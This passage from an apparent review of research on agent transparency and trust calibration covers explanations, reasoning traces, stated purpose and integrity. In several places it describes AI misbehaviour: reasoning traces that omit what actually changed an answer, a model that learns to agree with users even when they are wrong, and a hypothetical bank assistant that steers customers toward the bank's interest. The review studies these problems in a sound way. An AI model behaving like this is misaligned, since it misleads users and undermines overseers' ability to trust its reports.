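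A more common drawback of transparency is that it can slow people down. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of detail about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved their awareness of the situation without increasing workload. It also kept their comprehension of the system's reasoning from getting worse in complex traffic. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, which could be dangerous if a collision is seconds away.

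Students in the search task, by contrast, made correct decisions faster with more transparency. The bars saved them part of a calculation. The navigators' task was to understand the system, so its reasoning gave them more to interpret.

Where the information appears also matters. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested transparency in a full nuclear power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, licensed operators first worked with automated individual components. Showing the automation's activity next to those components, together with other visual and spoken information, lowered workload and helped operators respond faster and detect more problems. In another experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and two extra displays showed what it was doing. These displays did not improve awareness or reduce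 workload, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant. The operators may have been unable to watch both the plant and the agent, or the new displays may have distracted them from the plant.

Operators can also learn about an agent's process before a task begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told participants in a simplified ship-collision task which features of the situation an imperfect aid used. These participants followed the aid more and performed better. Such instructions take no attention during the task, but they cannot show operators that the aid has overlooked something in a particular case.

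The benefit of explaining an agent's process is harder to show when people only watch the agent. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied soldiers. One group saw the vehicle's current status, a second also saw the terrain features behind its behaviour, and a third also saw predictions and uncertainty. Neither awareness nor workload differed between the groups. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the terrain features but not the predictions.

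Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that Selkowitz and colleagues later tested displays for a similar robot. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better when the display included predicted outcomes. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. Each person used all four displays, which makes small differences easier to detect than they are when comparing three groups of about 15 people. Neither experiment required people to correct the robot, so better awareness could not lead to better overrides.

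### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the 17 experiments they reviewed by what the operator had to do, and found the strongest support for transparency when operators had decisions to make.

| Operator's role | Experiments | Overall pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no extra workload, but mixed effects on speed |
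| Supervising an agent and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better performance, with some gains in awareness and reductions in workload |
| Only watching an agent | 6 | No clear pattern |

An earlier review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), reached more cautious conclusions from five studies, including early versions of the experiments by Wright, Selkowitz and Stowers. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more sometimes reduced it. The findings on trust were also inconsistent. Trust rose in one study only when the display included uncertainty, and in another only when the display left uncertainty out.

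Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without added time or workload.

In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) was stricter about which results to combine. Of 46 eligible experiments, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten that measured how disclosing one more type of information affected task performance. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, also by Rajabiyazdi, concludes that these ten do not show that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still help in some cases. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, and many experiments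 lacked the figures needed for the analysis.

The analysis allowed the true effect to differ between settings. Suppose ten studies have an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.2. The true average could then plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.75. If the true effects also vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect in a new system could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.5. Even a reliable average gain would then give a designer little assurance that a particular display would help.

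The convoy experiment shows how such variation can arise. Telling people about the fog improved their decisions, but telling them the age of the report made their decisions worse. Both count as disclosing one more type of information, so their average effect could be close to zero, although the designer of a convoy display would have good reason to include information about the fog and leave out the report's age.

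Whether transparency appears to help also depends on the measure. In the search task with 131 students, transparency increased the share of right advice they accepted but did not increase the share of wrong advice they rejected. In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved people's awareness as measured by factual questions, but not as measured by their own ratings. An analysis of "task performance" may combine accuracy with speed, although one can improve while the other gets worse.

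The effect of a display also depends on workload and the agent's reliability. A display that helps someone with a single task may distract an operator who is also monitoring a plant. Even if a display gets people to use a mediocre agent again, it may not help them with the rare errors of a good one. Most experiments also tested people new to the work, and only four of the 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used subject-matter experts. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine learning aid, and there was no evidence that showing the aid's reasons improved performance, reliance, trust or workload. The students had to interpret weights and decision rules from a statistical model, which are harder to check at a glance than a missing storm symbol.

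## Explaining process to people who take an AI system's advice

Operators in the vehicle experiments could check an agent's reasons against a map, but people who take advice from an AI system often have nothing similar. They get a recommendation with an explanation, such as highlighted words, similar examples, a written argument or a record of the model's working, and have to use that explanation to decide whether to accept the recommendation.

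### Reasons for an aid's mistakes

Learning why an automated aid might err can lead people to trust it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of military terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

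This result casts doubt on the assumption that process information calibrates trust. An explanation that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier does not help students tell a good aid from a bad one, because it could be true of an aid that does so on one slide in 50 or on one slide in three. Like any general reassurance, it can correct under-trust in the good aid but will cause over-trust in the bad one.

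The same explanation could still improve decisions if students used it to choose which slides to examine. They could look twice at slides with deep shadows because the aid is less reliable there, rather than just using the shadows to excuse each mistake afterward. Process information therefore helps only if people apply it to the case in front of them, and later experiments suggest that they often do not.

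### Explanations that raise acceptance of all advice

Many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in most of them the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their score in such a test.

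Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

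Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen by software or by a person. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Some versions explained only the recommended answer, while others also explained the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low.

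People who saw only the answer and the confidence score judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82 per cent for people working without the AI. When the reasons for the AI's answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88 per cent. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy in any of the tasks, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. A review has only two possible labels, so lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes means that people accepted more wrong advice. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy,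 and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed the mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

The confidence scores may also have left little for the explanations to add. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. To add anything useful, an explanation had to show which of those 25 answers were wrong. Giving the case for both answers made people agree with the AI less often on these reviews, but the AI was still right on 18 of them, so someone who became equally sceptical of all 25 would lose more right answers than they gained.

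### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people ignore explanations when checking them takes too much effort. If reading the AI's reasons takes as long as doing the task, people may as well do the task alone or accept the answer and hope it is right.

A simple version of this account says that checking is worthwhile if:

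(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether she can end her lease with one month's notice. If the answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her £600, checking is worth up to £60. Reading the whole lease would take four hours, which she values at £80, so she accepts the answer without checking. If the assistant cites clause 14 as the source of the rule, checking takes five minutes and is clearly worthwhile.

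Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants decided which of four exits a path from the start would reach, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in small or medium ones. The largest mazes were grids of 50 by 50 squares and took the most effort to solve without help. The second experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, up, right". People given these directions followed more wrong advice than people given the highlighting, and as much as people given no explanation. Both formats described the same route, so they contained the same process information, but the written directions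 were much harder to check.

A third experiment made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group followed wrong advice, but the group had only 15 people. In a fourth experiment, people over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, checking could earn them at most an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

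These experiments were unusually favourable to explanations, because the reasons given for every wrong answer contained a visible flaw. An AI system that gives wrong medical advice may support it with reasons that have no such flaw, or none that a patient could recognise.

### Which explanations allow checking

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps the person verify the AI's answer. To support this, they sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the answer and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

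| Did the explanation allow checking? | Results | People with the AI did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The division is very neat, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They count written reasons as checkable in some question-answering tasks but not in others, and the results may have influenced these judgements. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance. One of those predictions, that highlighting would help in medium mazes, was wrong.

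The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI system's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to show where Einstein was born. But a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to show that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

Checking an explanation may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. A route that passes through a wall fails, but another route to the same exit might exist. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, a valid route to one would not show that the other two were farther away, so the explanation would have to include the shortest route to each.

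These differences make average effects hard to interpret. In 18 of the 29 results, the explanation showed which features had influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age or particular words in a review, and none of these explanations let people check the AI's answer. An average across all 29 would mostly reflect the effect of listing features. Several of the tasks also asked people to predict events that depend partly on chance, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, so no explanation could have shown the right answer.

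The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues has a similar limitation. It found that people with AI support did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. An average over many tasks does not show how the tenant would do with a clause number, which cuts the reading from four hours to five minutes.

An explanation can also prompt too much checking. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. An explanation that persuaded this person to check every answer would waste their time.

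### Making people think first

If people skip explanations to save effort, a designer can try to make them think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The first showed the AI's suggestion only after the person clicked a button. The second asked for the person's own answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

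The 199 participants in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, and it explained its suggestions by estimating how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

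| Measure | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI at all. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the other three-quarters would have fallen from about 72 to about 67 per cent. People who thought harder seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad advice.

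Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose a design based on users' preferences could therefore make the AI's errors harder for them to notice.

The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who followed the AI when it recommended the wrong ingredient fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The second group followed wrong advice less often to begin with, but partly because they made more mistakes of their own.

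Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait before every suggestion adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 decisions. Forcing also works only if people who look for a mistake can find it. In the meal task, the explanations compared possible replacements, which did not help people notice that the AI had overlooked the rice.

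### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, but these reasons do not necessarily describe how the model reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants looked for sources and took contradictions in an answer as a sign that it was unreliable.

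The researchers then tested these features with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

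The effort of checking may account for the difference. An explanation gives readers more claims to verify, while a link takes them to a page where they can verify one. Contradictions take even less effort to check, because readers need no outside knowledge to see that two statements cannot both be true. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so the three may have been less convincing for other reasons too.

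Explanations and sources made people more confident in their answers and less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. Skipping the follow-up saves time if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, people stop asking too early.

Sources do not always help. Biswas and Lin point to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer, and Kim and colleagues mention a study in which people rarely clicked on the links. A link makes checking easier only for people who open it, and others may take its presence as a sign of quality.

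Designers can go further and put the evidence next to each claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested such an interface for questions about research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the answers but not their reliance on them. The researchers partly attribute this to the interface being hard to use, and suggest that a single session may have been too short for people to learn how to act on their doubts.

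### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models produce a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these traces help people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each one eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

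Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The last column of the table gives d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
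|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they distinguished the two about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. The paper concludes that traces make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only the two-sided arguments improve judgement, but its figures do not support this view of traces.

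The evidence for two-sided arguments is promising but weak. The group shown them was the only one that clearly accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with no explanation, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. The difference between 54 and 47 per cent amounts to seven answers and could easily be due to chance. Even in the best groups, people judged only about 60 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so a trace did not make these problems easy to check for someone who could not solve them.

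How people felt about a trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Only half of all the answers were right, but people accepted 87 per cent of those whose trace they found helpful, and 56 per cent of their judgements of these answers were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent of the answers and judged 67 per cent correctly, perhaps because a confusing trace led them to doubt the answer.

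*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a description of a social situation, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning given for the verdict was either sound or contained one planted error. Participants said whether they saw an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

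| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Includes an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but overlooked most missing steps. This is a concern because missing steps were also the most common flaw in ordinary reasoning from six models. AI models given the same task had similar trouble with missing steps, so an automatic checker might not catch what readers miss. People who read a trace in everyday use may notice even less, because nobody asks them whether it contains an error.

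People's trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with the verdict. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system, so a trust questionnaire would have missed this effect.

Making traces easier to read might help people find such errors, but there is little evidence for this. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw traces with two visual layouts. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw traces, 17 with one layout and 16 with the other. The questions were so easy to check that the layouts had little room to improve accuracy. Some participants grew more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly checking itself, but most said that understanding the trace made them more confident, which would be a mistake if the trace's argument was bad.

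### Whether the reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the answer. People cannot judge this from how helpful an explanation seems. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model produced the answers and a different model wrote the arguments for them, so the arguments could not have recorded how the first model worked. Yet in 83 per cent of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the actual traces.

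A persuasive but unfaithful explanation cannot help people calibrate their trust in an agent's process, because a model with a poor method could produce the same explanation as a model with a good one. Readers learn how well the model argues and may mistake this for evidence of how well it solves problems.

Reasoning traces may not be faithful either. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models' answers do not always follow from their traces, and that a correct trace is only loosely related to a correct answer. So a reader may find an error in a trace and reject a correct answer, or find no error and accept a wrong one.

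Researchers can test whether a trace leaves something out by adding an influence of their own. Suppose they add a note to 100 questions saying that a professor favours answer B, and the model switches to B on 40 of them. If only ten of those 40 traces mention the professor, the other 30, or 75 per cent, omit something that changed the answer. This rate applies only to that model and that kind of hint. A model whose traces always mentioned the professor might still leave out other influences that nobody tested.

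Users often see even less than the trace contains. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces. If traces mention an influence in 60 per cent of cases, and summaries keep 70 per cent of those mentions, users will learn of the influence in only 42 per cent of cases.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether a person can verify an AI system's answer matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached it. For example, an assistant might tell a tenant that one month's notice is enough and cite clause 14 of her lease. Once she has read the clause and confirmed the answer, it doesn't matter to her whether the assistant guessed it from what most leases say and found the clause afterwards.

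This matters when she next asks who pays for repairs. If she has concluded that the assistant reads leases carefully, she may accept its answer without checking, even though her lease has an unusual rule about repairs. Clause 14 was good evidence for the first answer, but she can infer little from it about how the assistant would handle the second question. For that, she needs another clause to check or a record of how often the assistant has been right about unusual leases.

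## Explaining purpose: intended use, goals and values

A clause number or a reasoning trace helps people judge one answer, but information about purpose applies to everything an agent does. It can cover the range of uses the designers intended, or the goals and values the agent supposedly serves. For example, a bank might offer its customers an assistant built on a language model. The bank could describe the assistant's intended use by saying "This assistant explains our savings accounts and is not for questions about pensions", or its goal by saying "We built this assistant to put your interests first". Customers can use the first statement to decide which answers to doubt, but the second gives them a reason to trust every answer more.

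### Intended use

Suppose customers ask the bank's assistant 80 questions about savings accounts and 20 about pensions. It answers 76 of the savings questions and 12 of the pension questions correctly, or 88 out of 100. Customers who know the assistant is intended for savings questions can take their pension questions to a human adviser. If the adviser is always right, they get 96 correct answers. Customers who know only that the assistant puts their interests first have no reason to treat pensions differently, so they still get 88.

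A statement of intended use can also raise trust in an agent for the stated uses. Lee and See expect operators who know the designers' intent to trust automation to achieve the goals it was designed for, and the pasteurisation plant operators who read about the automation's purpose started with high trust. But an agent may be bad at a task it is intended for. For example, the bank might add mortgages to the list without testing the agent's answers about them.

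The limits can also be too narrow. A bank's lawyers may exclude pension questions because bad pension advice leads to expensive lawsuits, even if the assistant answers those questions well. Customers who take the statement as a guide to ability will under-trust the assistant. A statement of intended use is most helpful when the developers have tested the agent inside and outside the limits and set them where performance drops.

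A statement of intended use is less useful for a general chatbot, because its developers intend it for almost any task involving text. People can't tell from a list that includes law, cooking and programming which of the three the chatbot does badly. They need to know its success rate on each kind of task.

### Cars that share the driver's goals

Verberne, Ham and Midden found that people trust an agent more if they believe it shares their goals, in an experiment on adaptive cruise control published in 2012. Safety was one of the goals, so participants may simply have preferred the safer car. In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, the researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 61 people and left safety out.

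Participants ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed by importance. They then read descriptions of three cruise control systems that prioritised these goals either in the participant's order or in the reverse order. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the trustworthiness of systems with matching priorities at 4.40 and that of systems with reversed priorities at 3.95. This difference was significant in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-tailed test. The effect on acceptability was clearer, with ratings of 0.58 and −0.10 respectively on a scale from −2 to 2.

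Information about the system's actions made a similar difference. People gave 4.10 to a system that would control the car's speed and tell the driver when and how hard it would brake or accelerate, and 3.65 to one that would control the speed without telling the driver.

It is reasonable to trust a car more if it shares your goals, because a car that puts speed first will not suit a driver who wants a gentle ride, however well it works. But the participants never drove the cars. They rated them from a description alone, and would presumably have given the same ratings if it had been false. The experiment measured trust and acceptability, but did not test whether either was appropriate.

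Similarity can also raise trust when it has little to do with what the driver wants from the car. The Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars* describes the same researchers' 2015 experiment with a virtual driver called Bob. People who thought Bob looked, acted and thought like them trusted his driving more and worried less about their safety. A similar face is no reason to expect similar priorities on the road, though a similar way of thinking might be.

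### A robot's stated intentions

Stated intentions also affect how people judge a robot that can use force. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot that checked three visitors' credentials at an entrance and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The study varied the robot's reliability and its stated social intent. Reliability affected both how trustworthy people considered the robot and how willing they were to be vulnerable to it. The abstract reports an effect of stated intent only on perceived trustworthiness.

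A follow-up with 340 people, *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), also varied how much authority the robot had to make decisions. People trusted the robot more when its stated intentions were benevolent than when they were self-protective. The results suggested that intent matters most when the robot has discretion over how to carry it out. This makes sense because a robot that decides for itself when to use a weapon has more chances to be kind or selfish than one that opens a gate only for a valid pass.

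Neither experiment's reported results show whether people's trust matched what the robot could do. Someone could describe a robot as benevolent even if it often mistook visitors for intruders, and the description would not help people notice those mistakes.

"Intention" can also mean what an agent is about to do, which people can check within seconds. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play a cooking game with a simple software partner. The half who could see the partner's current goals and planned moves trusted it more, thought it contributed more to the team and pressed fewer keys themselves, but their scores were no better.

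Across all participants, scores were higher when people did more themselves and lower when they felt that the partner contributed more. People who could see the partner's intentions may therefore have relied on it too much. Le Guillou and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results can't establish whether this happened. The results do show that true and checkable information about intentions can increase trust without improving the team's results.

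### Honesty, transparency and openness about bias

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) compared people's trust in an agent with how well it performed. In the experiment, 160 people estimated the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. For each dish, they picked one of four answers, then saw the agent's answer and explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the agent could make the better estimate, and chose whether to submit its answer or their own. The agent was right on 11 of the 15 dishes.

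One group saw a basic explanation that gave the source of the agent's data, its estimate and its answer. The other three groups saw longer explanations that each began by declaring a value:

- The honesty explanations declared that honesty was important, then said how confident the agent was and why.
- The transparency explanations described how the agent had reached its answer, with pictures of similar dishes.
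- The fairness explanations described possible bias. For an Indian curry, for example, the agent said that only Western annotators had labelled the ingredients, and that none of them was listed as a chef.

Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate in a round if participants correctly identified the better estimator and chose its answer. If the participant and the agent were equally good, trust was appropriate as long as the choice matched the participant's belief. The researchers counted rounds separately as inconsistent if participants said that the agent was better but submitted their own answer, or the reverse, and noted whether the choice turned out well. The last column of the table adds the inconsistent rounds that turned out well to the rounds with appropriate trust.

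| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Over-trust | Under-trust | Choice contradicts belief | Good choice of whose answer to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 40.5% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 35.3% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 37.0% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 27.8% | 77.0% |

Openness about bias clearly increased appropriate trust, by about 13 percentage points over the basic explanation, but good choices rose by only 2.5 points. Most of the improvement came from people acting on what they said they believed, and less from better decisions. Some of the inconsistency was deliberate, as one participant said they had claimed to trust the agent and then not followed it to see what would happen.

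Over-trust was slightly higher and under-trust slightly lower with the fairness explanations than with the basic ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that admitting possible bias made trust more appropriate by increasing people's trust in the agent. Higher trust suited this agent because it was usually right, but could do harm with one that was wrong more often. One participant took the agent's admission of bias as a reason to trust it over their own common sense.

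Participants also rated their trust on a meter from 0 to 100. In the researchers' statistical model, the explanations that stressed honesty raised this rating by 7.8 points in rounds where the agent was wrong and by 3.2 points in rounds where it was right. Trust therefore fell less after errors, but it was hardly more appropriate than with the basic explanation. One participant said they trusted the agent because it "mostly talks about being honest".

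Declaring a value was probably not what made trust more appropriate, because all three longer explanations declared one and only one of them helped. Length doesn't explain the difference between them, since all three averaged 125 to 130 words, although the basic explanation averaged 55. The details about the annotators may have mattered more. They are process information, and they give people a reason to doubt the agent on Indian food in particular. The experiment did not test these details without the declaration, so it cannot separate their effects.

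### Warmth and personal references

An agent's friendly manner can suggest that it means well without showing whose interests it serves. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether a friendly manner affects trust and reliance. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

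The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its style varied across four versions. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. Another explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, a technique called contextualisation. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

Neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed people's trust in the assistant or their reliance on it. In each of the four groups, 54 to 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

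The two cues did affect persuasion, which Yazan and colleagues measured by how much confidence people lost in the experts. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each reduced the loss of confidence by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Style therefore appeared to affect people's confidence in the experts but not their decisions.

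Trust also did not match reliance among participants who said they knew a lot about AI. They considered the assistant less competent than others did but were more likely to follow its arguments. Participants who rated its competence highly were also more likely to follow its arguments, but emotional trust, or their feelings about the assistant, did not predict their decisions. Participants gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant highly to justify their choice.

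The study could not measure calibration because the budget question had no right answer. It shows that an assistant can change many people's decisions without seeming especially warm, but not whether those people were wrong to change them.

### Whether an agent can mean well

McGrath and colleagues describe a long-running objection to treating purpose as the machine equivalent of benevolence. Benevolence arguably requires intentions, and purely technological systems don't have any. On this view, when people judge a system's purpose, they are judging its designer.

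Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it "embodies the intentionality of the designers" because people design it with a purpose. They add that people may attribute motives to machines, especially machines that talk.

This reply works well for the pump controller. Its engineers want a steady flow of milk and write a rule that adjusts the pump whenever the flow changes. If the pump does something else, the rule or the equipment has a fault that someone can look for. What the engineers wanted is therefore a fairly good guide to what the controller will try to do.

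The reply is weaker for agents based on language models, because their developers don't write most of the behaviour as rules. They choose training data and reward the answers they prefer, and the model may learn tendencies they didn't intend. Suppose developers want honest answers but reward the ones human raters like best. If raters like being agreed with, the model may learn to agree with people even when they are wrong. A truthful account of the developers' intentions could then give users a false picture of the model.

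Older automation could also depart from its designers' intentions, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did after a cable came loose. But a model's learned tendency to agree with people can affect its answers even when nothing has failed.

It may also be unclear whose intentions count. The bank did not train the model behind its assistant. The model's developer may want it to give impartial advice, while the bank instructs it to recommend the bank's own accounts. A customer who knows only the developer's intentions will miss the conflict of interest.

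Users often don't need to decide whether a model has intentions. The bank's customers care whether the model's recommendations favour them or the bank, and they can learn this from cases where the two interests conflict. Suppose that in 30 of 100 recommendations, the best account for the customer is the one that earns the bank least. Both assistants in the table recommend the best account for the customer in the other 70 cases.

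| Assistant | Best account recommended when interests agree | Best account recommended when interests conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the customer | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 97% |
| Serves the bank | 70 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 76% |

An overall record of 76 per cent looks like that of an honest assistant with moderate ability. Only the figure for conflicts shows that nearly all the errors benefit the bank. This performance figure therefore also provides information about the assistant's purpose.

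### Where integrity belongs

Lee and See match integrity, meaning adherence to acceptable principles, with process, but honesty is hard to keep under one heading. In their table of concepts from earlier studies, they list "sincerity" under process and "motivation to lie" under purpose.

The distinction hardly matters for a pump controller, which makes no claims to its operator, but it matters more for an agent that talks. The bank's assistant might use an excellent method to find the best account and then recommend a different one. A customer who understood its process for comparing accounts would still be misled. Conversely, an assistant that always reports its findings honestly might have a poor method.

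Mehrotra and colleagues avoid the problem by treating integrity as a separate basis of trust. They leave out benevolence because it depends on a bond that develops over time, while people's dealings with agents are often short. For a designer, how integrity is classified matters less than explaining both how an agent reaches its conclusions and whether it reports them truthfully, since people can't infer the second from the first.

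### Published behaviour documents

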